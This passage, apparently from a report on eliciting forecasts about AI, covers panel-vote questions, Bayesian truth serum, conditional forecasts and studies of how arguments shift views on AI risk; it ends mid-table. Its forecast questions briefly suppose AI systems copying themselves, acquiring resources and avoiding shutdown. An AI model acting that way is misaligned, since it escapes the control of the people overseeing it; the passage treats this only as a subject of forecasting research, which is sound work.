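A predicted share of votes doesn't necessarily reveal what the respondent thinks about AI, either. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

So she believes 23% but should answer 36%. If the institute scored absolute error instead of squared error, her best answer would be 20%, the median of her distribution. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster said after answering that he had misread the question. Some of the answers behind the 23% are therefore likely to be probabilities after all, but nobody knows how many.

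The institute's researchers defended the question. They wanted to be able to score the panel's forecasts, and a plain question about rapid progress has no agreed outcome to score against. They also argued that a panel's judgment is worth more than one person's, and that even if a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to hear what he expects his colleagues to say. At first they also defended reporting the averages as probabilities, arguing that they had asked for predictions of a panel's verdict, as reciprocal scoring does. Karger pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

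Those are good reasons to ask about the panel's vote, but a share of votes is not a probability. The institute later accepted this and revised its report and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. One critic suggested asking for three numbers in future: the respondent's own probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it came. Only the last two could be scored, but readers would no longer have to guess the respondent's own view.

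LEAP's question about AGI asks for the probability that a majority of an expert panel will say AGI has arrived, which fixes the worst part of the problem. The answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. The probability that AGI arrives and the probability that the panel says so will be close if AGI would be obvious to everyone, and further apart if experts are likely to argue about it for years.

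### Answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, has developed methods for questions that may never have a checkable answer. They ask each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. Suppose a survey asks whether, on present evidence, AI is more likely than not to do most paid work better than people by 2100, and 40% say yes, but on average respondents expected only 25% to say yes. Most people answered "no", but "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer because more people chose it than respondents predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) argues that the surprisingly popular answer is the one to believe.

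For example, suppose that if "yes" is the right answer, 40% of people will have come across a good reason to give it, and if it is wrong, 10% will have come across a misleading reason to give it. Everyone knows these two figures, and before seeing any evidence, everyone puts the odds that "yes" is right at 3 to 4.

A person who has found such a reason multiplies 3 by 0.4 and 4 by 0.1, which gives odds of 1.2 to 0.4, or a 75% chance that "yes" is right. She says yes and expects 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5% of people to agree. A person who has found no such reason has odds of 3 × 0.6 to 4 × 0.9, or a one-in-three chance that "yes" is right. He says no and expects 20% of people to say yes.

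If "yes" is right, 40% of people say yes and the average prediction is 0.4 × 32.5% + 0.6 × 20% = 25%, so "yes" is more common than predicted. If "yes" is wrong, only 10% say yes and the average prediction is about 21%, so "no" is more common than predicted. A majority vote gives "no" in both cases. Comparing answers with predictions works because everyone predicts a share between 10% and 40%, while the actual share is either 10% or 40%.

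Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers. One was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered, so "no" was surprisingly popular. Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

The surprisingly popular method helped less when non-experts answered the questions most like those in a general survey. It reduced errors by 48% on questions about state capitals, but by 14% on general knowledge questions put to workers on Mechanical Turk. The average predicted split of opinion was between 40–60 and 60–40 on 81% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. Some workers may have had no idea how others would answer and put a number near 50%. If everyone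 does that, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's answer.

The rule can also fail when people predict others' answers badly. If 12% of respondents believe the Earth is flat but respondents predict, on average, that 6% will say so, "flat" is surprisingly popular. The proof requires people to know how common each answer would be if it were right and if it were wrong, which is hard to know for questions about AI in 2100. Even with ideal respondents, the rule only finds the answer that best fits their combined evidence, and much of the important evidence about 2100 doesn't exist yet.

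### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Prelec had already used the same comparison to pay individuals. His Bayesian truth serum gives each respondent a score with one part for her answer and one for her prediction:

score = ln(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ) + α Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

Here j is the answer she gave, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and yₖ is the share she predicted for it. ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first part is positive if her answer was more common than predicted. The second part is zero if her prediction was exactly right, and negative otherwise.

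In the example above, the geometric mean of the predictions is 24.3% for "yes", slightly below the ordinary average of 25%, and 74.7% for "no". If 40% of people answer yes, each of them scores ln(0.40 / 0.243) = 0.50 for that answer, and each person who answers no scores ln(0.60 / 0.747) = −0.22.

People do best to answer honestly under this scoring, as long as they expect the others to be honest too. It seems to reward saying yes, but people don't know the result when they answer. A person who believes "yes" thinks there is a 75% chance that "yes" will do well, so she expects 0.19 points from saying yes and −0.13 from saying no. A person who believes "no" expects −0.33 points from saying yes and 0.02 from saying no.

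The advantage comes from people treating their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view has reason to think it is more common than people who don't hold it will predict. A respondent who has never thought about AI has no such evidence, and neither does one who is convinced that her opinion is unusual.

Lehmann (2024) reviews the many schemes that followed, lists long-term forecasting among the areas where the serum might help, and suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply. Few members of the public could check from the formula that honesty is rewarded, so most would have to trust the researcher. They would also have to predict other people's answers, which for a question with seven ranges, like Zhang and Dafoe's, means giving seven percentages that add up to 100. Even so, according to Karger and colleagues, a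 2017 experiment by Frank and others found that the serum made people more honest in online surveys.

### Truth, honesty and agreement

Of these methods, only short-run questions compare forecasts with what happened, but the events they cover are not the ones people care about. The surprisingly popular answer is also meant to find the truth, and it has done so better than voting on questions with known answers, but answers about 2100 can't be checked yet. The truth serum tests honesty, so a person who gives her honest opinion can score well and still be completely wrong.

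Reciprocal scoring and panel votes both test whether forecasters agree with other people, but a panel vote is a better test of accuracy because the panel that votes in December 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then. Reciprocal scoring compares one team's forecasts with those of a second team, which in 2026 knows no more about 2100 than the first. The COVID-19 forecasts showed that two good teams can make the same mistake.

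For surveys of the public, a plain question may be better than any of these methods. Murphy and colleagues did not try to score answers to LEAP's question about how important AI will be by 2040, because they considered it inherently subjective. They asked for people's true beliefs and offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations. A survey about 2100 could do the same, and ask separately for a few forecasts that resolve within a year. Most people have little reason to lie about 2100. They are more likely to have no settled view, which paying them for honesty won't change.

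## How can people be asked what evidence would change their forecast?

Two bookkeepers may both say there is a 10% chance that AI will eliminate most jobs like theirs by 2035. If the number of bookkeepers fell sharply in the next two years, one would change her mind, but the other wouldn't, because she already expects that fall. One would start retraining now, while the other would wait until the chance was 80%. An interviewer has to ask two further questions to learn about these differences. The interviewer can ask "What would you have to see?" to learn a person's evidence threshold, an observation that would move her probability past a named level. Asking "How sure would you have to be before you did something?" shows her decision threshold, the probability at which she would act or support an action.

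### When is a probability high enough to act on?

A decision threshold depends on costs and benefits. Suppose one of the bookkeepers can take a training course for $3,000. If AI eliminates her job, the course will save her $20,000 in lost earnings, and if it doesn't, the course will be worthless to her. Let p be the probability that she loses the job, C the cost of the course and H the harm it would avoid. On average the course saves her pH, so she should take it when

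pH > C, or p > C / H

Her threshold is $3,000 / $20,000 = 15%, and she can work it out without any view about AI. If the course would save her only $10,000, the threshold rises to 30%.

Real decisions are more complicated. She may not have $3,000 to risk, or she may be able to wait a year and see what happens first. But even the simple version shows which evidence matters to her. If her forecast is 10% now, she would act differently after news that raised it to 20%, but not after news that raised it only to 14%.

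In their 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to indicate on a slider how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median threshold was 67% for the public and 65% for AI researchers, but answers varied widely in both groups.

Under the formula, a threshold of 67% would mean that the burden of moral consideration is two thirds as large as the harm it prevents when the system has experiences. Few respondents can have made this comparison, because the question didn't say what "some moral consideration" involves. It could mean anything from no longer insulting a chatbot, which is free, to withdrawing a popular one, which could lose a company a lot of money. The label "moderately confident" also stood for 65%, so some people may have chosen a phrase rather than a number.

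People seem to need much less certainty to support a precaution. The public's median probability that an AI system with subjective experience already existed was 5%, yet 85% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now. But the statement they agreed with didn't specify the risks or who faced them, so many respondents may have been thinking of risks to people.

A questionnaire for AI researchers, *‘AI Emergency Eject Criteria’ Survey*, asked what properties an AI system would have to show before they would agree to a complete halt to AI development. Its organiser hoped to find an answer that at least 70% of researchers would accept. The question combines the two thresholds. Two researchers could both answer "deceiving its developers" for different reasons. One might think that deception would raise the risk of disaster to 5% and that 5% is enough to justify a halt, while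 the other might think it would raise the risk to 60% and not support a halt for less. The organiser doesn't seem to have published any results, and a reader who later asked about them got no reply.

### Six questions and one equation

To get an evidence threshold that someone can later check, an interviewer needs six answers. For the bookkeeper, they might be these:

1. Her present probability. She gives a 10% chance that the United States will have less than half as many bookkeepers at the end of 2035 as it has now.
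2. An event that would change her mind and that other people could check. She chooses official figures showing that the number of bookkeepers has fallen by a fifth.
3. A date for the event. She chooses the end of 2028.
4. Her probability if the event happens by then. She says 50%.
5. Her probability if it doesn't happen.
6. The chance that it happens.

She isn't free to choose any numbers she likes for the last two. Let p be her present probability, a her probability if the event happens, b her probability if it doesn't, and c the chance that it happens. Her claim about 2035 can come true in two ways, either with the early fall or without it. The chance of the first is c × a, and the chance of the second is (1 − c) × b. Together they must equal her present probability:

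p = ca + (1 − c)b

So the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is, must average back to the present one. With p at 10% and a at 50%, her answer to the sixth question fixes her answer to the fifth:

| Chance that the event happens | Her probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 15% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | impossible |

If she gives the event a 30% chance, the futures in which it happens contribute 30% × 50% = 15% to her probability, more than the 10% she started with, so she can give it at most a 20% chance. At exactly 20%, those futures account for her whole 10%, so if the figures for 2028 show no such fall, she has to conclude that her claim is certainly false. Few people who say "that would get me to 50%" mean to commit themselves to this.

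Her answer also implies how closely she thinks the event is tied to the claim. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so moving from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. By Bayes' rule, this implies she thinks the event is nine times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

For example, suppose she gives the early fall a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, her claim comes true in 100, the early fall happens in 100, and both happen in 50. The fall therefore happens in 50% of the futures where her claim is true (50 of 100) and 5.6% of those where it is false (50 of 900), so it is nine times as likely if her claim is true. An interviewer can ask her whether she believes this, given that a recession or cheaper labour abroad could also reduce the number of bookkeepers by a fifth.

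The interviewer can ask for all four numbers, point out any contradiction and let the respondent revise whichever number she trusts least, so nobody has to do algebra during the interview. Metaculus asks for a and b in a format called a conditional pair. One example concerned a decline of Alphabet, first if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and then if it didn't. The forecaster's implied probability for the event can be calculated from the pair and her present probability, using c = (p − b) / (a − b). If the bookkeeper's forecast is 10% now, and would become 50% if the early fall happened and 8% if it didn't, her answers imply that the early fall has about a 5% chance.

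The equation also implies that if one test result would raise a person's probability, the other must lower it. It can therefore be used to identify people who would become more worried whatever happened. For example, someone may say that finding a dangerous ability in an AI system would prove the danger, and that a clean test would prove the system was hiding something.

### A search for questions that would change people's minds

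The 22-participant project that Karger described in the podcast looked for evidence thresholds. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

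*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with the subject. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the median was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

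Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then tried to think of events before 2030 that would change their minds. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took people about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four. For each question, participants gave the chance of the event and their probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

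They scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty, which reproduces the institute's figures, is

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The share of uncertainty that the answer removes is

1 − [c × h(a) + (1 − c) × h(b)] / h(p)

A very unlikely event gets a low score even if it would change the person's mind completely. The bookkeeper's forecast would move to 50% if her event happened. If she gives the event a 10% chance, finding out whether it happens removes 19% of her uncertainty. If she gives it a 2% chance, finding out removes only 3%.

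By this measure, the best question for the concerned group removed 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty, and the best one for the sceptics removed 1.2%. The table shows some of the median answers. At the start of the project, the median risk estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
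|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say their own estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
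| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning safety researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, though someone who simply defers to those people would give the same answer. Learning that economic growth had sped up, a topic that often comes up in debates about AI, would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either group.

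Some answers were not very stable. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% after about an hour's work. The second figure is lower than their estimate without the events. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Members of the public usually have a minute or less for a survey question, so their answers could be even less stable.

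The word "if" was also ambiguous. A participant asked about the risk if the government regulates AI might estimate the effect of the regulation itself, which would probably lower the risk. Or she might reason that a government would pass such a law only if AI had become frightening, and raise her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants read "if" in this second way, treating the regulation as evidence about the state of the world. A survey designed to find an evidence threshold should tell respondents to read "if" that way.

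### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

A question can tell both sides a lot without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated how far apart each pair of participants would be, on average, after learning the answer. The question about METR came out best. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were these:

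| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the two odds. When the two possible answers are weighted by that probability, the gap between the forecasts after the answer is known averages about 21.5 points (21.7 from the rounded numbers in the table). Learning the answer would therefore narrow the disagreement by about one point on average, or 5%.

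The equation for conditional forecasts explains why the figure is so small. Yael's two conditional forecasts must average to 22.9%, and Blake's to 0.2%. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, and Yael stayed above Blake in both cases, the average gap afterwards would equal their current gap. It shrinks only because they disagree about that chance. The average gap is still 22.7 points when weighted by Yael's 31.5% chance of the finding, and 20.9 when weighted by Blake's 15%.

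A question can close most of a large gap between two people's forecasts only if they agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice thinks the risk of extinction is 1% and Bob thinks it is 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and to below 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030, when they know whether it happened, they will agree almost completely.

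The real groups disagreed about how likely the METR finding was, with medians of 1% and 25%. They also disagreed about what it would mean, since after such a finding the median sceptic would still put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question could bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less.

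The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to moving up to 1% without contradicting themselves, for the same reason that the bookkeeper can't give her event more than 20%. Most of the narrowing that the researchers expect would come from METR finding nothing, which would make the concerned group less worried. If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart.

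The gap may not matter for some decisions. The groups also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who would support a policy at a 1% risk doesn't need to settle the disagreement first.

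### Conditional trees

Interviewers can also ask people one at a time what evidence would change their forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that would substantially change this probability, picked two to five of them, and estimated how much each would change it. The events form the branching points of a tree, with the final outcome at the bottom. Interviewees learned the basics of the method in about ten minutes, which suggests that non-experts could learn them too.

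An event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event in the tree had happened. This rule excluded dramatic events that were almost certain not to happen, since people would probably learn nothing from them.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with fixed rules for resolution. This mostly meant replacing general fears with events an outsider could check. One question, about AI taking control away from people, resolves as "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

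Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, and the researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the new questions removed more uncertainty than any of the platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = .025). The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

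The questions from forecasting platforms were fairly easy to beat, because people there choose questions that interest them, and most have nothing to do with extinction. The eight judges were also sceptical about the risk, so the scores reflect what would inform people like them. In the interviews, the experts cared more about whether researchers had learned to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm.

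Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the main question, four of the most informative events and the conditional pairs that connect them. This could help non-experts who can't think of an event themselves. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* similarly recommends taking another person's list of events and filling in your own probabilities, because it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. But respondents who are given a list haven't chosen the events themselves, so an interviewer who wants to know what they would look for should ask them before showing them the list.

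### Forecasts of the economy under three kinds of AI progress

Neither of these projects sampled the general public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 401 members of the public, along with economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers and superforecasters. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 in terms much like LEAP's, but respondents gave their own probability for each scenario instead of predicting a panel's vote. They also forecast economic growth, the share of adults in the labour force and other quantities for 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally and then assuming each scenario.

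This is the same method with three scenarios instead of two. A respondent's average forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, should add up to her average forecast without conditions.

In each of the five groups, including the public, the median respondent expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. Economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. If progress is rapid, so that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, they expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. Even progress on that scale would raise the typical economist's growth forecast by only about one percentage point.

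Conditional forecasts also let the researchers work out why people disagree. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 5% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 3.2% and 2.3%, and the gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Another two might both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but disagree about how rapid progress would affect growth. If one expects 7% growth with it and the other 2.5%, their overall forecasts are about 3.3% and 2.1%.

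Karger and colleagues divided up the experts' disagreement in this way and found that, for long-run outcomes, most of it was over what highly capable AI would do to growth and jobs rather than how soon it would arrive. A record benchmark score would therefore do little to bring their forecasts together. They would learn more from seeing what happens to output and employment in an industry where AI can already do most of the work.

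This result applies only to the experts. Members of the public might disagree with each other mainly about what AI will be able to do, and a demonstration could then change more minds among them than among economists.

The survey also shows that a forecast doesn't determine a decision. The median member of the public and the median economist gave the same growth forecast, but only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee and 37% a universal basic income, while the public favoured both. Both groups supported retraining, including 72% of economists. The two groups may have different decision thresholds or disagree about what these policies would cost and achieve.

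### Thresholds that don't work

A person can name a threshold that nobody will be able to check, such as "I'd worry if AI became truly intelligent." Careful question writers have the same problem. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals. But the median person in either group would not have changed their forecast based on whether researchers published at least four demonstrations of this in different fields. One participant objected that everything depended on who judged what counted as a demonstration.

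A sceptic had a different complaint about the same question. He had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show this. When the event has already happened, its chance is 100%, and the equation reduces to p = a. So someone who forecasts 10% and says she would move to 50% if AI helped to prove a famous theorem should already be at 50%, because Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. She may not have heard about the proof, in which case the interviewer can tell her and see whether her forecast changes. If she says she meant a different kind of theorem, she should describe it before anyone looks for further examples.

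Other thresholds are reached too late for people to respond. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% after two events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. By then many people would be dead, and it might no longer be possible to prevent worse. Similarly, if the bookkeeper's course takes two years and employers start replacing bookkeepers in 2028, official figures at the end of that year will come too late to help her. An interviewer can ask how long the response would take and then look for an earlier sign, such as large firms no longer hiring trainees.

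Finally, a person may name an impossible threshold, such as a robot winning the presidency, just to end the conversation. Naming a very unlikely event doesn't prove that he is insincere, because many of the sceptics did so honestly. A better test is to ask what would raise his forecast only from 10% to 15%. Someone who has thought about the subject can probably name a few such events, even if he might not change his mind when one of them happens. If he says that nothing could change his forecast, the interviewer should check whether his 10% is really 0%. If it is exactly 0%, then by the equation it must stay at 0% after any event he considers possible.

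## Do people's forecasts move when evidence arrives?

The bookkeeper said that her forecast would go from 10% to 50% if the number of bookkeepers fell by a fifth. This prediction about herself could be wrong. When the figures come out, she might barely change her forecast, or she might already have reached 50% for some other reason. Somebody has to ask her again to find out.

### Why a changed answer is not enough

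Suppose a man puts the chance of a disaster caused by AI at 20% in January and 30% in March. He may have read a good argument, learned that an AI system did something alarming in February, or heard that a famous scientist says 50%. Or he may have meant "somewhere between 20% and 40%" both times and picked a different number from that range. In the dementia study by Giustinelli and colleagues, people who had a range in mind typically had one about 20 points wide, so a 10-point change can easily be noise.

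To measure an argument's effect, researchers need a control group that answers the same question twice without reading the argument in between. If 30% of the people who read the argument raise their estimates, and 25% of the control group do too, the argument accounts for only about 5 of the 30 percentage points. Researchers should assign the readings at random, because people who choose to read an argument may already lean towards it. The control group should also read something, because being asked the same question again after reading about AI may suggest to people that they should change their answer.

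With enough people, upward and downward noise mostly cancels out in the average change, but not in the share of people who changed their answer. So that share is not very informative unless it is compared with the control group's.

### Five hundred people and eleven arguments

AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking.

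The estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points.

That means roughly 100 people raised their forecasts and 75 lowered them. If the arguments had no effect, and everyone who changed their forecast was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. So the evidence is weak even for the basic finding that the arguments made people more worried.

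The answer format affected how often people changed their answers. Those who used a slider changed theirs much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower estimates to begin with. AI Impacts thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look acceptable. People with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, although the buttons should have hidden many small changes. One button could cover 5% to 25%, so someone who went from 10% to 20% would have pressed it again. Perhaps people who typed a number remembered it and typed it again, while some people with buttons chose afresh each time.

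One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it ranked third from last in how much it raised their estimates. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise.

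A more charitable reading is that someone can be convinced AI will make a lot of music without thinking that this endangers anybody, and the question didn't specify what the argument was supposed to be compelling evidence for. That would also explain why the control changed people's estimates so little. But some answers are hard to explain on any reading. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and commented that most people expect AI to turn out well.

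The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a second species or a hostile agent came next. A repeat of the poll could easily produce a different order, because only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, and about 16 of those changed their answer.

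The first round showed a clearer shift, but against the arguments, as 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 polls. In that round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. It left them out of the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall. People in different rounds answered at different times, so this comparison is weaker than randomly assigning people within one round, but the counterarguments are the most likely cause of the difference.

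A reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument in future polls. If estimates then went up again, people might be siding with whoever spoke last, whereas estimates that ended up near where they started would suggest that people were weighing both sides' arguments.

### The argument that quoted a number

The argument from expert opinion did worst, worse than the one about music. The claim was that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. AI Impacts found the result interesting because people who worry about AI so often appeal to experts in public.

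For most respondents that was a reassuring number. The median estimate was 11%, so at least half of them had just given a figure more than twice as high as the experts'. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way from their own estimate to 5%, the average changes by

w × (5 − 24) = −19w percentage points

Even if people moved only a tenth of the way, the average would fall by 1.9 points, which is more than the typical real argument raised it. An argument meant to cause concern could therefore lower the average even among people who found it convincing.

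The same reader proposed this explanation and added that people's first answers were probably higher than their real beliefs, because the world would look quite different if the median person truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. On this view, people with no settled number in mind typed one that was too high, then got a better idea of a sensible answer from the experts' figure.

Psychologists call it anchoring when a number pulls people's estimates towards it even if it tells them nothing relevant. The poll can't separate anchoring from a reasonable response to the 5%, because a person who knows nothing about AI has a good reason to move towards the experts' figure. A better experiment would give random groups different figures, some of them equally true. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that AI researchers who answered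 a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. If AI Impacts had quoted 16%, the figure would have been above most respondents' estimates instead of below them.

If the experts' number changed readers' answers, those who started below 5% should have gone up and those who started above it should have gone down. But noise produces a similar pattern, because someone whose first answer was unusually high for them will tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever they read. So the fair comparison is with people who started at the same level and read about music. AI Impacts published its data, so anyone can make this comparison, though with about 45 readers per argument the result will be rough.

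### An hour with a speaker at Harvard

A live event gives people much more to react to than a paragraph does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

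The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which they record as 50% and 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

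The mean is a better measure of the change than the median. Because the ranges are so wide, the median can only stay the same or jump, and a few people switching ranges can move it by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

How much people moved depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject:

| Heard or read before | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Mean change (points) |
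|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it is weak evidence of anything.

The rest of the pattern is what one would expect if people were learning, since an hour of arguments offers little new to someone who has already read them, while a newcomer may be hearing most of them for the first time. But newcomers may also be more willing to go along with a confident speaker or a room full of people who seem to agree. Confidence rose most among people who had heard a little before, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they read this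 as a sign of real belief change, but a persuasive speaker with bad arguments could have the same effect.

The survey also asked about prior familiarity only at the end. A respondent who had just heard several arguments for the first time might have realised how little she knew and ticked "a little", although she would have ticked "a moderate amount" at the start. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

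This audience was not typical. People had chosen to come and hear about a book on AI killing everyone, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Nearly half said they had heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Forty people answered only the first, and some of them may have been unimpressed by the talk. If all forty had repeated their first answer in the second survey, the mean would still have risen by about 4.4 points, instead of 6.4.

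The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its authors. After listening to an hour-long argument that AI will kill everyone, people may give a higher answer out of politeness, even on an anonymous form. A future organiser could randomly assign half the audience to answer before the talk and half to answer after it. Nobody would see the question twice, and any difference between the halves would come from the event or from chance. Ruling out politeness would still require a second survey, answered at home a few weeks later.

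### Nine months of news

LEAP shows what happens over a longer period without anyone giving the respondents an argument. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. The average answers of people who took part both times were these:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
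|---|---|---|---|
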